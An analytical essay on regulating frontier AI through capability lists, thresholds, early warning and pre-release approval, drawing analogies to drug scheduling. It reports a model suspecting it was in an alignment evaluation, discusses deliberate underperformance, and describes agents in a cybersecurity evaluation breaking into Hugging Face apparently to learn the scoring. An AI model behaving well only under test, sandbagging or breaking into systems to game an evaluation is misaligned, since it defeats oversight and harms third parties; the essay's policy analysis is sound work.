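In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) argue that officials should normally regulate what people do with AI instead of setting technical thresholds. They compare such thresholds to EU rules on genetically modified crops, which applied to one method of altering DNA. Seed companies turned to chemicals and radiation, which also produce altered crops but fell outside the rules. Nvidia's A800 chip avoided an American export limit in much the same way.

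They would accept a technical threshold only if rules about use can't deal with the risk, the risk is severe and plausibly due to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. Help with making a pathogen probably meets these conditions, because punishing someone after an epidemic starts would be too late. Persuasion is a weaker case, since laws on fraud, advertising and elections already apply to many of its uses.

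Officials can extend a threshold to some of a model's successors. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer who compresses a large model, or trains a smaller one on its outputs, must count the computation that went into the original. The rule helps determine which models qualify as general-purpose, and it works like a generic entry on a drug list, which covers a family of related substances.

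### Models that may recognise a test

A laboratory can measure a molecule today and rely on the result next year, because the molecule doesn't react to being tested. Test results for AI models are less dependable, because a model may behave differently if it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

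A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But if it behaves well only when it suspects a test, the results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. This problem is probably worse for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability, because a model that completes a difficult task has shown that it can do it, provided that the answer hasn't leaked. A model that fails may lack the ability, be holding back, or need better instructions and tools.

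A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. The EU's code requires developers to guard against deliberate underperformance, and to work at least as hard to bring out a dangerous ability as a likely attacker would. Even so, someone may later find a better way to use a model that has already passed, so a developer may have to repeat tests on a model that hasn't changed.

Testing can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

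Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest keeping test questions secret and changing them often, because developers could train a model to pass a known test. This seems to conflict with the advance notice a list should give. Officials could reduce the conflict by publishing the capability and the required level while keeping the questions secret, as examiners do.

Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers still partly define safety by their own criteria, including when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare them across companies. This would make the choices easier to criticise, but it wouldn't show which ones were right.

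### Which entry covered the cryptography results?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found the results, one of which was a new attack. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026) concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the current US standards. Anthropic and OpenAI had also told the US government about other weaknesses, and said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to those findings.

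No entry fits this case neatly.

| Entry | Would it cover the results? |
| --- | --- |
| Cyberattack risk in the EU code | Probably, because it includes automated discovery of vulnerabilities |
| The EU's 10^25 threshold | It could cover the model, but the main duties apply when a developer releases one |
| Cyberattack clause in SB 53 | Probably not, if people rather than the model would carry out the attack |
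| OpenAI's cybersecurity category | Perhaps, if a flaw in a mathematical method counts as a vulnerability |
| Existing export lists | They cover products for breaking codes, but exempt basic research and published information |

The EU's code comes closest, although it would require a full assessment only before the model's release. SB 53 requires large developers to consider the risks of using models internally, but its list of catastrophic causes is narrower.

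A more basic difficulty is that these lists cover models, but the danger here comes from what a model found. Anyone who learns how to break a cryptographic method can use that knowledge without the model. Officials could list dangerous findings too, but doing so might obstruct private reports of security flaws, as the intrusion-software controls of 2013 threatened to do.

The developers' decision to tell the government mattered most in this case. A duty to report unexpected dangerous findings privately would make such disclosure depend less on developers' goodwill. The duty would need broad wording, because unexpected findings cannot be listed in advance.

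### What makes AI easier or harder to control

Lists of AI capabilities have some advantages over drug lists. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and their names are public, while the makers of new drugs often hide. Training such a model also takes large data centres that officials can find. Developers usually test models before releasing them, so officials could act before anyone is harmed, whereas the DEA often has to wait for seizures and overdoses.

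A company that runs a model on its own computers can also change it for every customer at once. It can block questions about pathogens and leave the rest of the model available, which is much less disruptive than putting a drug in Schedule I. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons, but most customers could carry on as before.

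None of this works once a developer publishes a model's weights. People can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't recall those copies. The EU's code partly accounts for this by exempting a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption removes obsolete controls automatically, which few other lists do. But it also means that one company can end the security requirements for every weaker model by publishing its own.

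Frontier AI may not stay limited to a few companies either. If training becomes cheap enough, small groups will be able to build models that only large companies can build now. Foreign developers may also publish capable models outside a government's reach, much as fentanyl production moved to Mexico.

Finally, the same capability often helps both attackers and defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break in or help the software's maker fix them. Listing the capability alone would restrict both groups, so officials would probably need to give trusted users wider access, as they do with registered laboratories.

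### How each design fits

| Design | Fit with AI | Best objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named entry | Useful for a quick order about one model | The developer's next model falls outside it |
| Generic entry | Good for compressed or modified versions of a listed model | Officials may be unable to prove which model a version came from |
| Analogue clause | Poor | Two models can have similar designs and very different abilities |
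| Effect-based definition | Good for severe hazards, such as help with a pathogen | Developers can't be sure in advance how officials will judge the effect |
| Threshold entry | Good for deciding which models to test first | Small models can become dangerous below the threshold |
| Early warning | Very good, because developers usually see new abilities first | They may lose business by reporting them |
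| Emergency listing | Good for models that a company runs itself | It comes too late for published weights |
| Periodic review | Useful for removing obsolete entries | Abilities can change completely between reviews |
| International consensus | Good for agreeing on definitions and tests | One government can block an urgent entry |
| Temporary national entry | Good while a few countries have most of the leading developers | A rival elsewhere can release an equivalent model |
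| Approval before release | Good in principle, because developers are few and known | Nobody yet has tests that reliably show a low risk |

Early warning has the strongest case, because every other design depends on officials learning what models can do. The EU has the beginnings of such a system. Its AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Since then the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the AI Office has presented a review of new capabilities, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). In 2025, the experts behind the code had complained that no one at the AI Office was responsible for following such developments.

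Approval before release would be the strictest option, since an unapproved model would stay off the market while officials examined it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the system for approving medicines could work for AI. That system depends on officials being able to identify the product, find the companies that make it, observe their tests and measure the risks. AI meets some of these conditions, because the leading developers are known and large training runs are hard to hide.

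An AI product is harder to identify than a medicine, which is the same molecule in every patient. A customer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and officials would have to decide when it had become a new product. The risks are also less familiar. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver and how to look for that damage, but there is no comparable record for an AI that helps to design a weapon or escapes human control.

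Approving models early and asking for further tests later would only partly solve this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in the United States in 2008. Within five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Officials could keep more leverage by approving a model for a small group of users and widening access only after each set of tests.

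Carpenter and Ezell think better tests could eventually make approval practical. Until then, a law that required proof of low risk could end up like New Zealand's drug scheme, under which no company has won full approval. Officials could start with a narrower requirement, such as having developers show that their safeguards against helping with pathogens withstand determined attempts to bypass them. That would leave many other risks untested, but it would give developers a standard they could try to meet.
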